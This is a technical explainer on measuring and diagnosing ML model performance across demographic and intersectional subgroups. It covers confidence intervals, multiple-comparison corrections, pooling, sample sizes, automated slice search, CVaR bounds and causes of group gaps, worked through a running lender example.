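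Lum and colleagues tested how often bootstrap intervals contain the true variance in accuracy across groups, using 100 groups with a total of 5,000 people. When accuracy was the same in all groups, none of the 1,000 simulated intervals contained the true variance of zero. When true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across groups, 10% to 15% of the intervals contained the true variance. Subtracting the sampling variance once from each resample raised this to between 60% and 68%, but when the groups were equal, still none of the intervals contained the true value. When they subtracted the noise from both the original sampling and the resampling, the intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time.

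The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained boosted trees on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database, to predict who earns over $50,000. They compared recall across 40 groups defined by race and age. The uncorrected interval for the variance in recall excluded zero, which would suggest a real disparity, but the double-corrected interval included zero.

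### Choosing the group on one half of the data

A simple way to avoid the bias from taking a minimum is to choose the group using some rows and estimate its accuracy using others. The evaluator splits the test set at random into two halves, finds the group with the lowest accuracy in the first half, and calculates that group's accuracy and interval from the second half only. Bad luck in the first half does not carry over to the second, so if all 20 groups have a true accuracy of 85%, the final estimate will average 85%.

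Choosing the worst group on one half of the test set and measuring its accuracy on the other half gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, but that group may not be the worst. Suppose 19 groups have 85% accuracy and one has 80%. With 50 rows per group in the first half, the evaluator will choose the right group only about a quarter of the time. The second-half estimate will then average about 84%, which is 4 points too high. The lowest group accuracy measured on all the rows would average about 77%, which is 3 points too low. Splitting also halves the rows used for the estimate, which makes the confidence interval about 40% wider.

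Splitting the test set works best when one group clearly performs worse than the others or when the groups are large. It is much more valuable when an algorithm has searched thousands of candidate groups, because the lowest score on the rows used for the search is then very weak evidence of that group's true performance.

### Intervals that hold for all groups at once

The other approach keeps all the rows and widens the intervals. If an evaluator calculates a 95% interval for each of 20 separate groups, the chance that at least one misses its true value is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the groups, so each interval has an error rate of 0.25%. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.02. For a group with 100 rows and 85% accuracy, the interval widens from ±7 percentage points to ±11.

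From these intervals the evaluator can construct one for the worst-group accuracy itself:

1. Fix the list of groups before seeing any results.
2. Calculate an ordinary 95% interval for each group and take the lowest of the lower limits.
3. Recalculate the intervals with the Bonferroni correction and take the lowest of the upper limits.
4. Report both limits, along with every group's estimate and number of rows.

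Only the upper limit needs the correction, because the lowest of the upper limits can be too low through bad luck in any of the 20 groups. The lowest of the lower limits can be too high only if the truly worst group's lower limit is too high, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If the lowest score in the example were the expected 78%, the normal approximation would give a wide range of about 70% to 90%, which includes the true 85%.

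When a rule sets a minimum level of performance, the choice of confidence limit determines whether a model must be shown to fail or shown to pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests. The "optimist's" test accepts a model unless some group's upper limit is below the required level. The "pessimist's" test accepts it only if every group's lower limit is above that level. Both set the limits 1.64 standard errors from the estimate, which gives a one-sided error rate of 5%.

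If the required accuracy is 80%, the lender's model fails both tests because group D's upper limit is only 74%. If group D were replaced by a group of 50 applicants with 84% accuracy, that group's limits would be about 75% and 93%, so the model would pass the optimist's test and fail the pessimist's. The pessimist's test gives the lender a reason to collect more data on small groups, while the optimist's can pass a model because there is too little data to show that it fails. Himmelreich and colleagues do not account for multiple comparisons in either test. This is harmless for the pessimist's test, for the reason given above, but it means the optimist's test will reject good models more often as the number of groups grows.

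Bonferroni is also wasteful when groups overlap, because it ignores the correlation between their estimation errors. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate limits that hold for many overlapping groups at once. Bootstrapping the largest estimation error in any group and using its 95th percentile as the margin for every group would work poorly, because the smallest groups have by far the largest estimation errors and would determine the margin. That margin would be hard to estimate and much too wide for large groups.

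Cherian and Candès instead rescale each group's error to stop tiny groups from dominating, bootstrap the largest rescaled error, and convert the result back into a separate margin for each group. For groups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the rows, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. The guarantee that the limits hold for all groups at once is exact only in large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, they did so 81% to 87% of the time with 100 or 200 test rows, and 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600.

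Cherian and Candès also distinguish between certifying groups and flagging them. To certify that a model performs adequately for a set of groups, an auditor should limit the chance of even one false certificate. To flag groups for further investigation, they consider it enough to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits this rate. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of K groups, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that is no larger than 10% times its position in the list, divided by K. The auditor then flags that group and all those before it, and on average no more than about 10% of the flags are false.

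Cherian and Candès tried this on 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They looked for groups with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. Earlier work had found a high rate among African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès traced it more precisely to younger African-American defendants, and they also flagged nearly every other group under 25.

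Recent medical audits mostly use simpler versions of these ideas. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all the remaining patients and applies a Bonferroni correction. With 20 groups, this takes 20 tests instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. Sutariya and Petersen let users exclude groups below a minimum size and use the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With K tests, this correction compares the smallest p-value with 5%/K, the next with 5%/(K − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold, so it detects at least as many differences as plain Bonferroni.

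### Pooling information across groups

Intervals only show how little is known about a small group, while pooling adds information from other groups' results. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows why pooling is tempting. Its evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients includes 2,689 women. Of these, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Combining sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gives 32 groups, and nearly half of them have fewer than 25 patients.

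The basic version, called partial pooling, moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, and moves it further if the group is small:

pooled estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σₖ²)] × (group's estimate − average)

Here τ² is the true variance between groups and σₖ² is the sampling variance in group k. Evaluators can estimate τ² much as Lum and colleagues do, by subtracting the sampling variance from the measured variance. Suppose the average accuracy is 85%, true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, and σₖ² is 0.85 × 0.15 / n, where n is the number of rows in the group. A group with a measured accuracy of 70% on 25 rows gets a pooled estimate of 81%. If the 70% were measured on 300 rows, the estimate would be 73%.

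Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average and greatly reduces the bias in the lowest estimate. If the model's true accuracy were 85% on all 20 groups, the estimated variance between groups, τ², would be close to zero and all the pooled estimates would be close to 85%. But a small group on which the model really is only 70% accurate may look almost normal after pooling, so an auditor looking for harm should also publish the raw figure and its interval.

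Herlihy and colleagues reduce this danger by pooling mainly across related groups. Their regression predicts each group's score from its sex, age band and race, so the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on the results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It also includes one term for each of the 32 groups, which allows a group to differ from what its attributes would suggest, and seven further features, such as the number of previous hospital visits. The fitting procedure, lasso regression, minimizes

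Σₖ (1/σₖ²) · (predicted scoreₖ − measured scoreₖ)² + λ · (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

Dividing by σₖ² gives less weight to small groups, whose measured scores are noisier. The penalty λ controls the amount of pooling. When λ is zero, the regression reproduces the raw estimates, and when λ is very large, it gives every group the same score. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, testing each candidate value on data left out of the fit.

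The regression method was tested on 20 evaluation sets drawn from 73,988 hospital admissions, with values from the full collection treated as the truth. Its estimates were much more accurate than the raw ones, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, though simple partial pooling did about as well overall. The regression's main advantage is that it provides confidence intervals. These were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals from an earlier Bayesian method were narrower still but missed the true value too often.

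Pooling did not narrow every interval enough to compare the groups. Herlihy and colleagues could not tell whether the groups differed in the rate at which the model missed patients who later returned to hospital. They caution that this is not evidence of equal performance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) likewise treats small groups separately, using Bayesian modeling where intersections are too sparse for the usual large-sample tests.

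### How many rows a group needs

It is better to find out before the test whether it can answer the question. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a group with 90% accuracy from one with 85%. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. With 80% power and the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the number of rows needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

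The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, the formula gives about 680 rows per group. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap half as large requires almost four times as many rows, about 2,500. A Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons raises the 680 to about 1,300. With only 100 rows per group, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more.

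Group D makes up 3% of the lender's applicants, so a random test set would need about 23,000 rows to include 680 from D. Recall is measured only on defaulters, who make up a fifth of the group, so including 680 of them would take 3,400 applicants from D and a test set of about 113,000 rows. Sampling more people from small groups requires far fewer rows, and the evaluator can then reweight them to calculate overall accuracy.

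Comparing two models on the same group takes fewer rows, because both can make predictions for the same people and only the rows where exactly one is right affect the comparison. If the models are 90% and 85% accurate, and exactly one is right on 9% of rows, about 275 rows are enough.

Some groups will remain too small whatever the evaluator does. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as unresolved and publishing its raw disparity, interval and size, along with the smallest difference the test could have detected. If there is reason to suspect harm, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the decision procedure works. That seems better than the two common alternatives, dropping the group or merging it into an "other" category.

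### Test rows and training seeds

Many machine-learning papers print a small number beside each score. This is often the standard deviation over several training seeds, which readers can easily mistake for the sampling error. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as a network's initial weights, so the standard deviation over seeds measures how much the score depends on those choices. If the test rows stay the same, it does not measure how much the score would change with different people in the test set.

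On Shoppers, the dataset of online shopping sessions that Kim and colleagues use, the uncertainty from the finite test set is much larger than the published variation across seeds. The test set has 1,233 sessions, of which roughly 185 end in a purchase. The worst groups contain only sessions with a purchase, so each has at most about 185 sessions. For a group of that size, the 95% interval around TabPFN's reported worst-group accuracy of about 58% would be about 7 points either way, and for a smaller group it would be wider. The published standard deviation over three seeds is 0.5 points.

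The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each attribute divides the purchases into two groups. An even split would leave about 92 in each, giving an interval of 10 points either way. The reported figure averages the lowest group accuracy for each of three attributes, but this reduces the uncertainty less than averaging three independent samples would, because all three use the same 185 purchases. TabICL, another pretrained model, has a standard deviation of 0.00 over seeds. Its predictions barely depend on the seed, but its score is still uncertain because it comes from the same small set of purchases.

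Seed variation can also be the bigger problem. GEORGE, the clustering method, has a standard deviation of 14.5 points across seeds on the same dataset, so a developer who trains it once could get a much better or much worse model than average. More seeds would give a better estimate of GEORGE's average performance on these 1,233 sessions, but would not reduce the error that comes from having only 185 purchases.

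Changing the split between training and test data brings in new test rows. In tenfold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the table into ten parts and trains ten models, testing each on the part left out of its training, so every row is tested once. Across the 12,330 sessions in Shoppers, this would raise the number of tested purchases from about 185 to about 1,850 and narrow the 7-point margin to just over 2 points. The result describes the training method more than any single model, and the margin is only approximate because the ten models share most of their training data. For a benchmark meant to compare methods, the larger number of tested purchases justifies these limitations.

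## Searching for failing groups that nobody named

A fixed list of groups can leave out the people a model serves worst. If the lender's model fails for self-employed applicants who recently moved house, an audit by sex, age and region may not show it. Evaluators can instead use an algorithm to look for groups for which the model makes unusually many mistakes.

Searching for failing groups is difficult because there are so many possible groups. Suppose a table has 20 columns with five possible values each, and a group consists of the rows with particular values in some of those columns. There are 100 groups defined by one column, 4,750 by two, 142,500 by three, and about 3.7 quadrillion in total. Most of these contain no rows, but a search still has to rule them out without checking each one.

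### An exact search, step by step

Researchers call groups of this kind slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe an algorithm that finds the K worst slices according to a score. It needs only the table and an error for each row, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The score rewards a high error rate and penalizes small size. For a group S with n_S of the table's n rows, it is

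score(S) = w · (error rate in S / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − w) · (n / n_S − 1)

The weight w sets the balance between the two. The whole table always scores zero, and the algorithm reports only groups that score above zero.

The weight w strongly affects the scores of small groups. The lender's group D has only 3% of the rows, but its error rate is 30%, compared with 11.7% overall. At w = 0.95, the default in Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, D scores −0.13, so the algorithm would not report it. At w = 0.99, D scores 1.23, the highest of the four groups. Their pseudocode lists a default of 0.5, but at that value no group can score above zero, even if it contains every mistake.

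The search starts with broad groups and adds one condition at a time:

1. Divide numeric columns into bins, so that every condition has the form "column = value".
2. Score all groups with one condition. Drop any with no errors or with fewer rows than a set minimum, by default 1% of the table or 32 rows, whichever is larger.
3. Combine the remaining groups to form groups with one more condition. For example, "renter and under 30" and "renter and self-employed" combine into a group with all three conditions.
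4. Calculate an upper limit on each new group's score, and discard the group if the limit is too low.
5. Score the groups that are left, update the list of the K best, and return to step 3 until there are no candidates.

The upper limit holds because adding a condition can only remove rows, so a group never has more rows or more mistakes than a broader group that contains it. The narrower group's error rate can still be higher, so the search can't discard a group just because its error rate is ordinary.

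Suppose the lender's table has 2,500 renters, with 400 mistakes among them, and 700 applicants with short credit histories, with 80 mistakes. There are then at most 700 renters with short credit histories, with at most 80 mistakes among them. The minimum group size is 100 rows, so with w at 0.95 the highest score this group could reach is 0.60, from 80 mistakes in 100 rows. If the search already has K groups with scores above 0.60, it can skip this group and every narrower group inside it without counting any rows. It can also skip any group whose upper limit is zero or less. At this weight, a group needs more than 1/19 of all mistakes to score above zero, so the lender's search can drop any group with fewer than 62 of the 1,170 mistakes.

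On the Adult census data, with 32,561 rows, the search took at most 68 seconds, even with no limit on the number of conditions. On 192 million rows of advertising data, a cluster of computers searched groups with up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. In two other datasets, strongly correlated columns kept groups large even after many conditions, so Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four, and the result is exact only up to that number of conditions. An open-source Python library, Sliceline, implements the algorithm. The same search works on tables that describe images, as in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025).

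### Broad groups or all groups

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier algorithm, Slice Finder, which looks for large groups with simple descriptions. It flags a group if the difference between the group's loss and everyone else's is statistically significant and has a large effect size, meaning that it is large relative to how much individual losses vary. Slice Finder limits false discoveries with alpha-investing, a method that uses part of an error budget on each test and restores some with each discovery. Unlike the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, alpha-investing does not require the number of tests in advance.

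Slice Finder adds conditions only to groups it has not yet flagged, which keeps its list of results short but can make it miss the worst group. In Chung and colleagues' census example, the log loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, and the effect size for men was 0.28. With a threshold of 0.25, Slice Finder would flag men and never examine any narrower group of men, however high its loss.

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis avoid this in *Looking for Trouble* with DivExplorer, which evaluates every group above a minimum size. It reports each group's divergence, meaning the group's rate minus the overall rate. In their COMPAS data, the false positive rate for predicted reoffending was 8.8% overall and 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offenses. The choice of score changed which group was worst. By overall error rate, the worst group with at least 10% of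 the defendants was African-Americans under 25 who had spent less than a week in jail, whose error rate was 9.8 points above average.

Because it has results for every group, DivExplorer can also divide a group's divergence among its conditions. It does this with Shapley values, which it computes by adding the conditions in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. Among the men aged 25 to 45, the number of prior offenses contributed most, followed by race, while sex added little. The full results also show conditions that reduce a gap. African-American men had a false positive rate 6.2 points above average, but for those with no prior offenses the difference was 0.9 points.

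DivExplorer seems the most suitable of the three for finding the worst group, because it measures the model's performance on every group above the chosen size. SliceLine can leave out a small group with a very high error rate, as it does with group D, and Slice Finder can stop before it finds the worst group. The results of all three depend on which columns the evaluator includes and how the evaluator divides numeric columns into bins.

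### Auditing as a learning problem

Rules such as "renter and under 30" are only one way to define groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, consider any chosen class of rules over a set of protected attributes, including rules that select people whose weighted sum of attributes passes a cutoff. As an example of the fairness gerrymandering they want to prevent, suppose that race and sex are independent, each with two equally common values, and that a model accepts only black men and white women. The model rejects every black woman and every white man, but checking one attribute at a time shows no disparity, because it accepts half of men, half of women, half of black applicants and half of white applicants.

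Kearns and colleagues measure a group's violation by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. Black men make up a quarter of this population, and their acceptance rate is 100%, compared with 50% overall, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. An audit looks for any group in the class whose violation exceeds a set limit.

Kearns and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to a prediction problem. The auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone, using only rules in the class. If the decisions were unrelated to those attributes, no rule could do better than always guessing the more common decision. In the example, a rule that predicts acceptance only for black men is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Kearns and colleagues prove that this advantage of 0.25 guarantees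 a violation of at least half that size, 0.125, either for the group the rule describes or for everyone outside it. The violation for black men in the example is exactly 0.125.

They apply this to acceptance rates and false positive rates, but an auditor can also use it for accuracy by predicting where the model makes mistakes. Ordinary accuracy is then a poor objective for the auditor's rule. Even in group D, the best guess for each applicant is that the model is right, so the most accurate rule would not single out the group. The auditor can instead look for the group with the largest value of

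(1/n) · Σ (eᵢ − ē), summing over the rows i in the group

where eᵢ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and ē is the overall error rate. This equals the group's share times its excess error rate. For D it is 0.03 × 0.183, or 0.0055, and for C it is 0.0040. Because of the weighting by size, a very small group can never have a large violation, however badly the model serves it.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than data. With d yes-or-no attributes there are about 2^d intersections, but the number of rows needed to estimate all the violations grows only in proportion to d. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find the largest violation in polynomial time, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. In practice, methods such as logistic regression and boosting often solve learning problems that are hard in the worst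 case, and the audit succeeds whenever they do. But if the learner finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether there is no failing group or the learner missed it.

The class of rules also needs a limit. Kearns and colleagues point out that an auditor allowed to choose any group could pick the people a model misclassified, and so find a failing group for every imperfect model.

### The worst-off share of rows

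CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average loss over the fraction π of rows with the highest losses, drops the rules altogether and considers every possible group at least that large. An equivalent formula is

CVaR(π) = min over η of [ η + (1/π) · average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on row i. The minimum occurs when η is the cutoff that separates the worst-off fraction π from the other rows.

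No group with at least a share π of the population can have an average loss above CVaR(π). For any η and any group with a share a ≥ π of the rows, the group's average loss is at most η plus the group's average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0). That average is at most 1/a times the average over all rows, because the rows outside the group cannot contribute less than zero. Since 1/a ≤ 1/π, the group's average loss is at most the expression in brackets. This holds for every η, including the one that minimizes the expression, where its value is CVaR(π).

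The bound covers groups nobody has thought of, but it can be too loose to be useful. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, CVaR equals the earlier limit on a group's error rate, e/π, capped at 100%. For the lender, whose overall error rate is 11.7%, the limit is 58.5% at a 20% share and 100% at a 10% share, because a group that small can consist entirely of mistakes. Any two models with the same accuracy have the same CVaR under this loss, so it gives no information about how their mistakes are distributed.

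A smooth loss reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose every applicant has a 10% risk of default and the model correctly predicts 10% for everyone. The average log loss is 0.33, but CVaR at a 10% share is 2.30, the loss on the people who happened to default. Nobody could have identified those people beforehand, and no better model exists.

### Limiting what a group can depend on

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) solve this in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* by letting groups depend only on chosen attributes, Z. They replace each row's loss with μ(Z), the expected loss for rows with the same values of Z, and calculate the CVaR of μ(Z). This averages out mistakes due to chance but keeps those associated with Z. If Z includes all the features and the true outcome, the measure becomes ordinary CVaR.

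If Z is just membership of the lender's groups A to D, the worst 20% of applicants are everyone in D and C and some of B. Their average error rate is 16.5%.

| Minimum share of applicants | CVaR over individual mistakes | Worst case when groups depend only on A to D |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 30% |
| 10% | 100% | 19.5% |
| 20% | 58.5% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| 100% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

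An evaluator can also start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share at which the worst-case loss does not exceed it. If the lender accepts an error rate of 15%, that share is 30%, so any mix of A to D with at least 30% of the applicants has an error rate of 15% or less.

When there are many attributes, or continuous ones, the evaluator has to estimate μ(Z). Li and colleagues first train a separate model on part of the evaluation data to predict the loss from Z. On the other part, they take the rows with the highest predicted losses, average those predictions, and correct the result by adding the average difference, actual minus predicted loss, on those rows. They then swap the roles of the two parts and average the results. If exactly the chosen share of rows is selected, each part's result is the average actual loss on its selected rows, so the method resembles the sample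 splitting described earlier.

If the second model predicts losses badly, it will select rows that aren't the ones where the model under test performs worst, and the estimate will make that model look more reliable than it is.

Li and colleagues tried the method on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely. They compared four models that predict the dose, and let Z include every feature. For the worst-off 5% of patients, the expected squared error was as much as six times the average. Linear regression, a simpler model, did about as well as XGBoost and random forests at every group size. In a separate test on satellite images, adding the true label to Z made the worst case much worse.

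The result is a number for a group that has no short description. To find out who is in the group, an evaluator still has to examine the rows with high predicted losses, for example by fitting a small decision tree to them.

### Clustering similar cases

Another approach is to group similar cases first and then measure performance on each group. Cases can be compared by their learned representations, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates for each input. Similar inputs get similar lists. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Hidden stratification means that the data contain distinct subgroups that nobody has labeled.

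They combine a representation of each image from a separate pretrained network with the tested model's predictions. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping clouds of points, then sorts the images into 15 clusters. They fit the clusters on validation data, then assign test images to them, without using the true diagnoses.

Two measures assess the result. The performance gap is the disparity in accuracy between clusters. Average purity measures how well the clusters match known attributes, such as sex or lesion color:

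average purity = (1/|A|) · Σₐ max over clusters s in Sₐ of [ n(s, a) / (n(s) + c) ]

Here A is the set of attribute values and Sₐ contains the clusters in which a is the most common value. n(s) is the number of images in cluster s, n(s, a) is the number of those with value a, and c is a constant that lowers the score of small clusters. If c is 10, a cluster of 100 images with 80 from women has a purity of 80/110, or 73%. The formula counts only the purest cluster for each value, so average purity can be high even if other clusters are very mixed.

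On the X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some. Accuracy varied much less between groups defined by recorded attributes. The clusters did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so an audit by those attributes would have missed them. On the skin images, one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had an accuracy of 5%.

That last result calls for some caution. For accuracy to be so low, the model must have called at least about 680 of the benign lesions malignant. The clustering uses the model's predictions, and malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so a cluster that forms around the prediction "malignant" will contain mostly false alarms, whether or not the images have anything else in common. This is a milder form of the problem with CVaR.

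Most of the evidence for clustering comes from images, including the results in *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a newer method that forms clusters from the human-readable concepts a model predicts. The evidence on tables is less encouraging. Chung and colleagues planted failing groups in census data by randomly flipping outcomes, and k-means clustering found them much less accurately than a search over rules did. The clusters were also hard to describe because their members varied in many columns.

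*Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) is an alternative designed for tables. It saves copies of a model at several points during training and records p, the probability each copy gives to a row's true outcome. The average of p(1 − p) across the copies measures how uncertain the outcome remains. Rows with low uncertainty are "easy" if the average p is high and "hard" if it is low, and the remaining rows are "ambiguous". These labels depend on the true outcome, so the hard rows may be people with unusual outcomes whom nobody could have picked out beforehand. Ambiguous rows are more useful for an audit because *Data-IQ* can recognize similar cases among new people before their outcomes are known.

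### Confirming that a found group is real

A search this large makes chance findings a much bigger problem. Suppose a group has 100 applicants and a true error rate of 11.7%. The chance of 25 or more mistakes is about 1 in 6,000, so among 60,000 such groups, about ten would have that many by chance. With w at 0.99, SliceLine would give all ten a positive score. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that minimum group sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely, but inspection is a weak safeguard because people can easily think of a reason why almost any group might be difficult.

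Sample splitting is a much better check, as long as the lender writes down the exact rule before looking at the second half. If the lender tests five groups this way, it needs to correct for five comparisons instead of many thousands. The lender may need to collect new data for a small group, because the held-out rows will contain too few of its members.

Fresh data can confirm that a gap exists, but people still have to judge whether the group is sensible. They can test it by removing each condition in turn and moving the cutoffs slightly. If applicants aged 37 to 41 have a high error rate but those aged 36 to 42 do not, the boundaries probably fit noise. If removing a condition barely changes the result, the simpler group is better, and DivExplorer has an option to drop groups with such redundant conditions. The evaluator should also check that the rule uses only information available when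 the model makes its prediction. A column filled in after a borrower defaults, for example, would let the search select defaulters directly.

*Divisi* (2025) is an interactive tool that lets data scientists re-rank and edit the groups that a fast approximate search finds, and see how much those groups overlap. In a study with 13 practitioners, it helped them uncover surprising patterns and encouraged them to explore more thoroughly. Overlap matters because ten reported groups may contain mostly the same people. Someone who knows the lender's business might recognize all ten as recent immigrants with short credit histories. The lender can then add that group to its fixed list and check it in every later audit.

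## Finding out why a group does worse

Once the lender has confirmed that its model is less accurate for group D and that chance doesn't explain the gap, it has to find out why. More data from D will help if the training data includes too few of its members, but not if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Five causes are common, and several can apply at once.

| Possible cause | Check | What might help |
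|---|---|---|
| Too few training rows from the group | Add rows from the group and see whether its error falls | More rows |
| A different relation between features and outcome | Compare the shared model with one trained on the group alone, or with one that has the attribute as a feature | A model that accounts for the difference |
| Less informative features | Compare groups at equal training sizes, then add new features | Better features |
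| Noisier outcomes | See what error remains when nothing else helps | More cautious use of the predictions |
| Faulty labels | Compare the predictions with a second measure of the outcome | A better label |

A simple comparison can narrow these down. Predicting repayment for everyone in group D would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 30% for the lender's model, so noisy outcomes can account for at most 20 of those 30 points. The model flags 66 people in D as likely to default, but only 18 do. At the usual threshold of 50%, at least half of them would be expected to default if the model's estimates were accurate, so it overestimates their risk. If the labels are right, either the model was trained on too few applicants from D or the pattern it learned from other groups doesn't hold for them.

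### Too few rows

A learning curve shows how error changes with the amount of training data. The lender trains the model several times, each time including a different number of randomly chosen applicants from D and leaving the rest of the training data unchanged. It then measures the error on the same test applicants from D. Suppose the error is 45% with 100 applicants from D, 36% with 200 and 30% with all 400. A curve of the form

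error = 15% + 300% / √n

fits all three results. It predicts an error of 22.5% with 1,600 applicants and never less than 15%. Three noisy points are a weak basis for a forecast, so the lender should repeat each run with different random draws and use the curve only to judge whether more data is worth collecting.

If the three errors were 31%, 30% and 30%, more of the same data would probably not help. A flat curve shows only that this type of model, with these features, has stopped improving, so a different model or other features might still predict D well.

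The lender can also compare groups at equal training sizes by training one model on 400 applicants from A and another on 400 from D. If the first model still beats a constant guess for A by much more than the second beats one for D, the main cause is less informative features or noisier outcomes in D, rather than a shortage of rows.

No analysis of the existing columns can separate those two explanations, because both leave the same unexplained variation. The lender has to collect new data, such as rent payments, and see whether predictions for D improve. If no data it can obtain improves them, it may as well treat the remaining error as noise.

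### Whether one rule fits every group

Suppose that among applicants with identical records, 10% of those in A and 40% of those in D default. If 90% of these applicants belong to A and the rest to D, the best single prediction for all of them is 13%, which understates the risk in D. Giving each applicant from D nine times as much weight in training raises the prediction to 25%, which is too high for A and still too low for D. To predict 10% and 40%, the model needs the group as an input, or some other feature that accounts for the difference.

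If these applicants had the same default rate in both groups, reweighting would not change the best prediction for them. It could still help a model that is too simple to fit everyone at once, but it would do little for a flexible model with plenty of data.

There are two ways to check whether the relation between features and label differs for the group, and it makes sense to try both. One is to train a separate model on the group and compare it with the shared model on the same test rows. If the separate model does better, the relation probably differs. If it does worse, the relation may still differ, because the separate model was trained on far fewer rows. The other way is to train the shared model with and without the group attribute as a feature. This uses all the rows, so it can detect smaller differences, but the model may not use an attribute that matters only for a small group.

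The lender may not be allowed to use the attribute in its final model. As Blattner and Nelson explain, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids using protected attributes such as minority status to build credit risk models. Where researchers can make the comparison, it shows how much accuracy the group loses when the model leaves out the attribute.

### When features explain a gap

A model's accuracy can also differ between groups because their members have different features. If applicants with short credit histories are hard to predict in every group, the model will be less accurate on a group with many of them, even if it treats similar people alike. Pfohl and colleagues propose a check for this and work out when its results can be trusted.

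The check reweights the whole population to resemble the group. Each row i gets a weight wᵢ, the probability that someone with that row's features belongs to group a. If mᵢ is the score on row i, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a mistake, then

Mₐ = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Tₐ = (average of mᵢ within group a) − Mₐ

Mₐ is the performance expected from the group's features alone, and Tₐ is the part of the gap those features do not explain.

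Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants have thin files, meaning their credit reports contain little history. The model is 75% accurate for them and 91.6% accurate for everyone else. In group D, 240 of the 300 applicants have thin files, so the weight is 240/2,000 = 0.12 for each thin-file applicant and 60/8,000 = 0.0075 for each of the others. The weighted accuracy is 78.3%. Overall accuracy is 88.3% and D's is 70%, so thin files explain 10 points of the 18.3-point difference and leave 8.3 unexplained. With many features, the evaluator trains a second model to predict group membership and uses its probabilities as the weights.

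An evaluator can control for the true outcome or the model's risk score in the same way. Which of the three explains a gap depends on how the groups differ, and Pfohl and colleagues describe the possibilities with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In half of the graphs, the features cause the outcome, as when a loss of income leads to default. In the other half, the outcome causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. Within each half, the groups can differ in three ways:

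- If features cause the outcome, the groups may differ in their features but not in how these relate to the outcome (covariate shift), in that relation but not in the features (outcome shift), or in both.
- If the outcome causes the features, they may differ in how common the outcome is (label shift), in the features that go with each outcome (presentation shift), or in both. For example, a disease may be equally common in two groups but have different symptoms.

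The next table shows which control removes the difference in performance under each structure.

| How the groups differ | Best model without the attribute | Best model with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features or risk score | Features or risk score |
| Label shift | True outcome | Risk score |
| Any of the other four | None of the three | Risk score |

Predicting loan defaults illustrates the last column. The best model that uses the group attribute is calibrated in every group, so people with the same score default at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Accuracy then differs between groups only because some have more people with uncertain scores near 50%.

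Covariate shift is the only one of the six structures where adding the group attribute to a model doesn't improve its predictions. So if controlling for features removes the performance gap in a model without the attribute, and adding the attribute doesn't improve predictions, the groups probably differ mainly in their features. If a gap remains after controlling for features, the relation between features and outcome probably differs too.

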